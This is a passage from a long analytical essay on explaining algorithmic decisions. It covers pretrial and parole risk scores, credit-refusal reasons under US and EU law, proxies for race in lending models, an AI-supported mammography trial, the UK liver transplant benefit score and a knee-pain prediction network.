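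Whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA depends on how bad one considers each outcome. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights for the harm of a new crime, of cash bail, and of requiring bail from somebody who would have behaved well. As cash bail is given more weight, showing judges the score comes out better under more of the combinations. Under some other combinations, the data are inconclusive. Robbins's insistence that people take responsibility for a decision makes good sense here, because records can't determine how many unnecessary nights in jail are worth one prevented burglary.

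### Age at first arrest

Even if a risk score improved every outcome, a judge would still have to decide whether she may hold a particular factor against a defendant. Age at first arrest is a hard case. According to the Wisconsin corrections department, quoted by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high COMPAS score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

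An early first arrest may show that someone started offending early, which seems relevant to whether he will stop. But it also depends on where police patrol and whom they suspect, even if the prediction based on it is accurate. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model whose developers used convictions instead of arrests for this reason. That excludes people whom police arrested wrongly, but it can't add offenders police never looked at. If two boys shoplift at 13, only the one in the heavily policed neighbourhood will have an early first arrest.

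In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that treating people as individuals doesn't rule out statistical prediction. In her view, people are entitled to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, so they must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and choose to avoid those facts. She also rejects using unchosen properties, or facts that reflect an unjust distribution of advantages, as evidence that someone has broken the law.

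Missed court dates pass this test fairly easily, because defendants know they have to turn up and most of them can. Having a parent in jail clearly fails. Age at first arrest is harder to judge. The 13-year-old could have chosen not to steal, but he could hardly have anticipated that an arrest at 13 rather than 18 would raise his risk score at 35. He also had no say in how many police officers patrolled his street. On balance, it seems courts shouldn't use age at first arrest, even where it predicts well.

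The PSA leaves out age at first arrest but adds points for being under 23, which nobody chooses either. Current age is easier to accept because everyone is young for the same number of years, so the burden falls on each person in turn. A defendant loses the points when he turns 23, whereas an early first arrest stays on his record for life.

Youth causes a different problem at sentencing because it can be both a reason for a lighter sentence and a sign of higher risk. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, partly because young people are less to blame. The court in Loomis's case acknowledged that risk has no bearing on how much punishment a person deserves, which is one reason it told judges not to use the risk score to set the length of a sentence.

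The Wisconsin court was less careful about gender, accepting COMPAS's use of it on the ground that this makes the scores more accurate. But accuracy shows only that a consideration is relevant, as the mug-shot study made clear. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The Court held that Oklahoma's statistics weren't enough to justify the difference. The Wisconsin court didn't have to decide whether the same principle applied to COMPAS, because Loomis had based his claim on due process rather than equal protection.

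### Parole

Risk is a more natural question at a parole hearing, because a court has already set the punishment and the board decides how much of it the prisoner must serve in custody. Parole boards were also among the first to get statistical help. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, using 21 facts about each man. He gave each man one point for every fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violation. Of the men with the highest totals, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with the lowest.

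Burgess gave every factor equal weight, half a century before Dawes defended the practice. His method was completely transparent, and any clerk could have added up the points. But the factors included the nationality of the prisoner's father and a "social type", such as hobo, ne'er-do-well or farm boy, and most parole boards today would immediately reject several of them.

A parole board that rejects age at first arrest as a factor also has to check for combinations of other factors that reveal it. A model can infer that police first arrested a prisoner at 13 if its inputs show that he is 30 and that his record goes back 17 years. The board could see both facts in a points score and remove the length of the record, but it might never notice that an opaque model was combining them.

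## Refusing credit and giving reasons

Eric Loomis never found out how much any of his answers had counted towards his COMPAS score. By contrast, when a US bank turns down a credit card application, federal law requires it to tell the applicant its main reasons.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011.

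A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific, principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, under which a lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

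The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a loan officer decided by her own judgment, the reasons must come from what she reviewed in the file. The duty therefore applies to the decision, whether a person or a model makes it, as Robbins thinks it should.

But the reasons given to the applicant can contain very little information. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She learns which factor counted against her, but not enough to judge whether it supports the refusal.

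An applicant can still use the notice to find mistakes. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender that considers credit history must also consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents her, if she asks. If the notice mentions a missed payment that was really a fault in the lender's software, she could raise it under this rule.

### Deriving the reasons from a points score

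The commentary suggests two ways to pick the principal reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can come from all applicants or from those who only just passed.

The invented points score from the start of the report can show what difference this makes. The applicant had 6 points, where more points mean more risk. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with 3 points or fewer. Suppose also that of every 100 applicants with exactly 3 points, 50 have only high debt, 30 have a missed payment and a young credit file, and 20 have high debt and a missed payment but also a high income.

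| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Missed payment | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Young credit file | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

A lender that gives three reasons would tell her "debt, missed payment, income" if it compared her with all applicants, and "missed payment, debt, length of credit history" if it compared her with applicants who barely passed. Both notices are accurate, and the commentary allows both methods. But she might look for a better-paid job after reading the first notice, or wait a year after reading the second.

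For this score, SHAP produced the same numbers as the gaps from the average of all applicants. So the commentary's method is a way to calculate SHAP by hand in the simple case where points add up.

### Deriving them from a network

The neural network has no points to compare, so the lender needs a post hoc explanation. Suppose the network's estimate is 38% for this applicant and averages 19% for applicants who only just passed. A tool such as SHAP might attribute 7 of the extra 19 percentage points to her debts, 5 to the missed payment, 4 to her postcode, 2 to the young credit file, and 1 to several hundred other facts combined.

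The lender would probably report the top four factors because, according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender can't leave out the postcode, since the commentary forbids omitting any factor that was a principal reason.

Suppose the lender removes the postcode and the network picks up the same information from 40 other inputs, such as which shops and cash machines she uses. If each adds a tenth of a percentage point, together they add 4 points, but none comes close to the top four, so the notice would list three respectable reasons and none of these inputs. To prevent this, the lender would have to recognize that the inputs are related and add their effects together before ranking them.

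Explanation methods also disagree with one another, as Krishna and colleagues found, and the regulation doesn't say which to use. In January 2025 the CFPB reported in *Supervisory Highlights: Advanced Technologies Special Edition* that its examiners had looked at how some credit card lenders with machine learning models chose the reasons they gave for refusing credit. The examiners told lenders to test whether their methods identified the real reasons.

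### The circulars and what remains of them

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse someone if it can't work out the model's reasons for the refusal. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) summarizes the CFPB's position as being that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

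Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the nearest box when none fits. According to BH Law PLLC, one example was a model that turns somebody down because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even though the model may well have used her profession as a sign of income.

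Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, under a new acting director, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency gives general reasons, such as reducing the compliance burden, and doesn't argue that either circular misread the law. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

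The circulars interpreted duties that already existed, and those duties remain. In April 2026 the CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B, but the National Consumer Law Center confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the section on refusal notices did not change. The commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors "actually considered or scored", so a lender would be unwise to assume that using an opaque model now excuses it from giving reasons. A federal investigation is less likely, though, because the CFPB also announced in the withdrawal notice that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require. It pointed out there that the states have powers of their own.

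### A consideration that only a model may use

Regulation B also has something close to Robbins's list of acceptable considerations. Lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. They may not consider whether the telephone directory lists a number under the applicant's name, although they may consider whether her home has a telephone. (Directories often listed a household under the husband's name, which presumably made a listing a proxy for sex.)

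Lenders may base a decision directly on an applicant's age when they use a credit scoring system, but not when a loan officer relies on her own judgment. The system must be derived from data, be statistically sound, and treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones.

Robbins assumes a person can decide whether a consideration is acceptable before choosing a decision procedure. Under this rule, however, whether a lender may use age depends on whether the weight given to age came from data. That makes some sense, because a loan officer's impression of how reliable 25-year-olds are may be a prejudice, while a fitted weight at least reflects how 25-year-olds repaid. A lender that based its scoring on its officers' opinions would not be allowed to score age.

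The preference for data has exceptions. Lenders may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children, and they must judge the reliability of part-time income from the applicant's own circumstances instead of group averages, even if the statistics are accurate.

### SCHUFA and the phone contract

In the European Union, the right to reasons comes from data protection law, so it also covers firms that score people but don't lend. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect somebody. It entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

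A woman didn't get a bank loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, gave the bank a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it told her what the score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the bank had made the decision. That argument would have left her with nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

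In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This remains true if a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. So the company that calculated the score, and has the information needed to explain it, may have to do so even if the lender sends the letter of refusal.

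The Court ruled on what a company has to explain about an automated decision in C-203/22, in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

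The Court suggested that a company could tell a person to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it is no more useful for vetting.

Companies can't withhold an explanation just by invoking trade secrecy, either. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no access to such a review. An expert at the authority could examine considerations and weights that the applicant never sees, so this review resembles Robbins's vetting more than anything else in either legal system does, though it happens only after a dispute has begun.

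The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and adds duties for anyone who builds or uses them. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Someone who receives a seriously adverse decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

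The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

The Act's high-risk category leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, which fits Robbins's view that this task needs no explanation. But the Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a lender that refuses applicants under a crude hand-written rule avoids duties it would have if it used a carefully built machine-learning score. Robbins objected to this kind of distinction in the principle of explicability.

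### Who gained from better predictions

This compliance work is worth doing only if learned models predict default better than simpler ones. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Predictably Unequal?* with records of about nine million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They used a logistic regression and a random forest, an opaque model that averages many decision trees, to predict which borrowers would default within three years.

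The forest did slightly better, with an AUC of about 0.86 against 0.85 for the regression. This means it would rank about one more pair of borrowers in every hundred correctly. On nine million mortgages, that can still be worth a lot of money.

Switching from the regression to the forest lowered the estimated risk for a larger share of White and Asian borrowers than of Black and Hispanic borrowers. When Fuster and colleagues simulated a mortgage market in which lenders made this switch, interest rates differed more both between racial groups and within them.

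Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the forest's greater flexibility, rather than to its inferring borrowers' race from other facts. To see how flexibility can have this effect, suppose low, middle and high earners are equally numerous and default at rates of 24%, 6% and 3%. The best-fitting straight line gives estimates of 21.5%, 11% and 0.5%. A flexible model that learns the true rates raises the estimate for low earners by 2.5 points and lowers it for middle earners by 5. A racial group with more low earners and fewer middle earners than another therefore loses out, even though the model has learned nothing about race.

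This is awkward for vetting because both models have the same list of inputs. Income is an acceptable consideration in both, and the flexible model uses it more accurately. The group's estimates rise because the straight line had understated the risk of its low earners.

### The Duke team's readable model

A third option, between the regression and the forest, is a readable model that is more flexible than a straight line. In 2018 FICO ran a competition using records of about 10,000 people who had requested a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on their home. Contestants had to build an opaque model and explain it.

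Chen, Lin and colleagues, from a team led by Rudin at Duke, entered FICO's competition with a model that didn't need a separate explanation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes how they sorted 23 facts about each person into ten groups, such as late payments and recent applications for credit. A small points score estimates risk from each group, and a final score combines the ten estimates. A loan officer can see that an applicant looks risky mainly because of late payments, then open that group to see which ones. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team tried, and FICO gave the team a special award.

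The team also knew which way most of the facts should count, and prevented the program from learning, for instance, that a worse payment record makes someone a safer borrower. People chose the facts, and the program learned from the data how much each should count. Robbins's loan example treats knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, as if it included knowing how much each one matters.

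The model isn't completely transparent. One of the 23 facts it uses is a risk score that somebody else calculated, so a loan officer can see how much the score counts but not what went into it. Ten thousand records is also a small number for a large lender, and an opaque model might perform better with millions.

TabPFN-3 consistently beat logistic regression on loan data, but that comparison doesn't settle this question. Lenders rarely publish such comparisons for their own models, but the online lender Upstart told the CFPB in 2019 that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart's model also used extra information, such as education, so the figures don't show how much of the gain required an opaque method.

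The CFPB reported in January 2025 that some credit card lenders' models had more than a thousand input variables. Its examiners searched for alternatives with publicly available software and found models that seemed to treat groups more equally while predicting about as well. That suggests the lenders hadn't looked very hard for such models. On the evidence so far, lenders do need models learned from data, but Rudin seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants an opaque one.

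### The input fallacy

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that reviewing a model's inputs is the wrong way to decide whether its lending is acceptable. The fallacy is to infer that the decisions are acceptable because the inputs are. She argues that fair lending law developed when people made lending decisions using a few variables, and it was reasonable to ask what a loan officer had looked at.

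She uses simulated lending decisions, based on real mortgage applications from Boston, to show where several ways of controlling inputs fail. Removing race from the data does little when a model can infer it from the other inputs. Removing proxies as well doesn't solve this, because nearly every useful fact about a borrower carries some information about race, and a model with many inputs can combine weak signals. Restricting lenders to a short list of traditional inputs wouldn't work either, because inputs such as credit scores already reflect past disadvantage. It might also exclude newer facts that would help people with little credit history.

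An officer who carefully checks each input for a link with race can still miss links that appear only when inputs are combined. To take an artificial example, suppose that in each of two racial groups, half the people have a prepaid phone and half shop at a discount chain. Neither fact alone helps predict an applicant's race. But suppose also that 90% of one group has both or neither, while 90% of the other has exactly one. If the groups are the same size, anyone who knows both facts can then guess the applicant's group correctly nine times in ten. The four-line points score has only six pairs of conditions, so the officer could check them all. A model with a thousand inputs has 499,500 pairs, and even more combinations of three.

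This gives Robbins a better argument for short rules than the catch-22 does. It also weakens his account of vetting, because a person can judge every consideration on a list acceptable and still approve a decision that depends on race. But the short rule needn't be written by hand, since a program can fit the weights of four conditions.

A Massachusetts case involved a possible proxy for race. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest's model included the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. This rate plainly bears on repayment, and many loan officers would accept it as a factor. The attorney general alleged that using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest hadn't tested its models for such effects. Earnest settled,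 so no court ruled on her allegations.

### Testing what the model does

Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes. A regulator would run the lender's model on a fixed set of applicants, before or after the lender starts using it, and compare the results for different groups. The regulator could check whether the model treats borrowers with similar finances alike, and whether it widens or narrows the gaps under the lender's previous method. The results would reflect the effect of a proxy spread over 40 inputs even if nobody had noticed the proxy.

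Regulation B had long allowed something similar. Under the effects test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method would meet equally well. Since many models often predict equally well, this gave lenders a reason to search for a less harmful one. FinRegLab, a research organization, found in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) that software that searched many versions of a model generally produced better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than dropping suspect inputs.

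The rule of April 2026 removed the effects test. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argued that the statute has no wording about effects and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports instead. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies that somebody designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group.

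If training produces a model that uses shopping habits as a stand-in for race, and nobody at the lender intended this, the new rule doesn't seem to forbid the result. It is less clear what happens if the lender finds out and keeps using the model. The change may even discourage lenders from testing their models, because a lender can't be accused of knowing about a problem it never tested for.

Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies that test models for discrimination filed one in Washington in May 2026. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July, and that written arguments run until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed the other on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in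 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. For now, as NCLC explains, people can still bring claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some states' laws for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

Testing outcomes is also difficult, because somebody must choose which outcomes to compare and, as Amsterdam found, different measures can show bias against different groups. The lender needs to know applicants' race too, but Regulation B mostly bars it from asking, except for mortgages. To check whether a model unintentionally relies on proxies for race, testers therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are proxies themselves.

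The refused applicant still needs the notice to find a mistake in her own case, but she can't learn from it whether applicants of another race with the same debts got the loan.

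## Detecting disease and allocating scarce treatment

A dermatologist examining a mole and a transplant service allocating a donated liver might both use a learned model. Whether the mole is malignant is a matter of fact that a laboratory can usually establish, but no laboratory test can determine which of several hundred patients ought to get the liver.

### The moles nobody biopsies

Robbins's main medical example is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless. In the research he cites, from 2017 and 2018, programs did this better than dermatologists, who couldn't have written such a program by hand. Robbins thinks the decision doesn't need an explanation, so he doesn't count this example against the catch-22. Nobody requires a doctor to explain why she suspects a mole, and a biopsy shows whether the label "malignant" was right.

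Biopsies check only the moles a program flags as malignant, because patients whose moles it labels "harmless" go home without one. Suppose two programs each classify 1,000 moles, of which 50 are malignant. The first flags 90 moles, and biopsies find cancer in 45 of them. The second flags 60, and biopsies find cancer in 30. Half of each program's flags are correct, so the biopsy results look equally good, but the first program missed 5 cancers and the second missed 20. If a doctor would have caught some of those 20 without the program but sent the patients home because of it, the program has harmed them.

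Robbins admits that mole classifiers perform poorly on dark skin. He says this is a problem of accuracy and has nothing to do with explicability, because the program doesn't treat dark skin as a reason for anything.

Robbins seems right that a list of the considerations behind a program's decisions wouldn't reveal that it works worse for some groups, but an overall accuracy figure can hide this too. If a program catches 92% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin, and 5% of the cancers in the test are on dark skin, it catches about 90% overall. Judging the program on its accuracy, as he recommends, therefore requires measuring accuracy separately for each group and following up the patients it cleared to find any cancers it missed.

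### What the MASAI trial counted

Swedish researchers have done that kind of follow-up for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported screening.

The AI was a commercial program called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network commonly used for images, so it is opaque. It gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to the paper, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

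Robbins defended the program that listens to emergency calls by saying that callers are no worse off if it misses a cardiac arrest. The software here needs a stronger defence, because when it gives a woman a low score, one radiologist reads her scan instead of two. If that radiologist misses a cancer that a second would have caught, the software has made her worse off.

In early results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 using the standard method, and did 44.2% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But the number of cancers found at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed.

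The final results, published in January 2026, filled that gap. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are the closest thing in breast screening to the malignant moles that nobody biopsies. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the raw counts:

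| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI support narrowly passed the test. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance, though some news reports presented it as a benefit of the software. The trial shows that radiologists could do far less reading without missing many more cancers.

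The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would have gone unnoticed for two years under the standard method. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble, and treating those women harms them. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between the two. If AI support had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

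Longer follow-up should help, since the most important outcome is how many women die. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths take so long to measure. It adds that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company in Bangalore, told the news agency PTI, in remarks carried by The Telegraph India, that the software would need testing in India because the country has a mixture of equipment and no national screening programme. As with moles on dark skin, software that works well in one population may not work as well in another.

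Despite these doubts, MASAI is a strong example of the kind of justification that London and the reliabilists have in mind, which does not require anyone to know what the network responds to in a mammogram. The trial also tested the radiologists and the software together, so its results measure the decisions women received.

### Five years after a liver transplant

Researchers could count mistakes in MASAI because everyone agrees that a missed cancer is a mistake, but people disagree about who should get a liver. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, stopped offering most livers region by region and began ranking adults on a national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the aim was to save more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

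For each donated liver, the scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient it might suit:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

A donor liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score, which is the patient's predicted survival with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each prediction, using the national transplant registry. The models use 28 facts about the donor and the patient. Doctors already knew what to consider, and the researchers used the registry data to estimate how much weight to give each factor.

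In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that the score worked against younger patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a 2024 study in The Lancet confirmed a severe bias. The bias is surprising because a young person usually has the most years to gain from a transplant.

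The explanation is that the score counts only the first five years. Here is an invented example with two patients:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Benefit within five years** | **1.5** | **2.5** |
| Total years left, without a transplant | 4 | 2.5 |
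| Total years left, with a transplant | 30 | 15 |
| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **26** | **12.5** |

A 60-year-old can rank ahead of a 30-year-old for a transplant when the ranking counts only the next five years of survival, even if the 30-year-old would rank first with no time limit. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they have less to gain within five years, and the ranking excludes the decades after that.

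The 4.5 in both columns is realistic. According to Narayanan and colleagues, about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, and expected survival within the window is about 4.5 years for most groups. The first number in the subtraction therefore hardly varies, and the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. The old regional system measured roughly the same thing with a simple formula based on a few blood tests.

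An official who vetted the 28 considerations would have had no reason to reject any of them. Age is clearly relevant to survival, and the models seem to have been right that older patients on the list die sooner. If the models had predicted survival over a lifetime, being older would have counted against a patient instead of in their favor. The mistake was in the target. The scheme was meant to save years of life, but the models predicted only how much of the next five years a patient would live. Writing the weights by hand wouldn't have helped, because even a doctor's perfect rule for gaining the most life within five years would have put the 60-year-old first.

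In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that stopping at five years would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data beyond that.

### What the transplant service changed

The first correction concerned patients with cancer. The scheme used separate models for them, fitted to different data. Together, the models implied that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score.

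This error resembles the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, except that reading the models wasn't enough to expose it. Each was an ordinary regression with visible weights, but the error appeared only when somebody compared one model's predictions with another's. Narayanan and colleagues say people could detect it only by running simulated patients through the system.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it manually set to zero the weight for whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, although this factor was statistically significant when the models were fitted. People can therefore overrule one learned weight without having to set all the others by hand.

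Neither change affected the five-year window. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) still describes it as the current cap and asks for more emphasis on the years gained after it. (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.)

By then a formal review of the scheme was under way. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and adopt a score based on need, with measures of quality of life. It also recommended an appeals process and a calculator for patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* says the review is complete and names the two people who will lead its implementation. In late 2025 the organization's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and introduce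 the changes.

Adjusting for age might achieve little if the target stays the same, since other facts, such as a patient's disease, also carry information about age. Changing the target to need could leave younger patients' priority unchanged, because they would still tend to survive longer on the list. The outcome depends on whether need is defined only as the risk of death. PSC Support argues that it shouldn't be, and describes patients who call their time on the list "years lost".

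Counting every year gained would fix the ranking of the 30-year-old but could put less urgent patients first. In the invented example, the 60-year-old can gain at most 15 years, so she would rank above him even if he were likely to die this week and she could wait four years. Many doctors would think he should go first. People can estimate from records how long each patient will probably live, but they have to decide for themselves how much urgency should count against years gained. Robbins's view that people should work out their reasons before automating a decision applies better to this choice than to the 28 weights.

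### Pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors agreed on the considerations in the liver score, and in the catch-22, that kind of agreement is the standard for judging a model. A study of knee X-rays suggests that this standard can be wrong for a whole group of patients.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Radiologists usually grade these X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. If the grade captures everything important in the knee, the extra pain must come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

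Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested this by training a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain each patient reported. They trained it on 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with the same severity score.

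The standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap, and the network's score accounted for 43%. For instance, if Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be about 9 points among patients with the same grade and less than 6 among patients with the same network score. This suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from something visible in the knee. Pierson and colleagues point out that doctors developed the standard grades decades ago in white British populations.

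Suppose the network rates a knee as severe but a radiologist gives it a low grade. If she checks the network's rating against the considerations she was taught, she will find nothing to support it and will overrule it, rejecting the better measure of the patient's pain. That could affect treatment, because doctors use severity when deciding who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's score instead of the standard grade would double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%.

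The knee network may have produced part of this result by detecting patients' race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. If the knee network did this, its score would account for some of the racial gap just by standing in for race. Comparing a patient's two knees avoids this problem. The patient's race is the same for both, so a score that picks out the more painful knee must be responding to something in the knee itself.

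Predicting pain also differs from predicting who will benefit from surgery, so the study is stronger evidence for revising the standard grade than for operating on twice as many knees.

The training target made the difference here too. If Pierson and colleagues had trained the network to predict radiologists' grades, it would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. They trained it to predict how much knee pain patients reported, so it could do better than the radiologists.

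### Explicability as a principle of medical ethics

*AI4People* proposed adding explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics. Some ethicists replied that medicine doesn't need a fifth principle. Ursin and colleagues argued that the existing duties to avoid harm and obtain informed consent already require doctors to explain AI to patients. Cortese and colleagues argued that explicability can't be a principle because it matters only as a means of satisfying the other four.

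*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) accepts that explicability serves the other principles but holds that it can still be a principle itself. The four principles originally sat between general moral theories and the practical demands of medicine, and people who disagreed about theory could still agree on them. The paper argues that explicability can sit at the same level because it connects technical requirements for AI with what moral theories demand, such as being able to hold somebody responsible for harm.

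The paper also considers the objection that doctors' own decisions are opaque, and that the principle would therefore condemn much ordinary medicine. It answers that people can explain a doctor's decision by looking at her social environment, including the norms she absorbed in training, even if she can't give her reasons.

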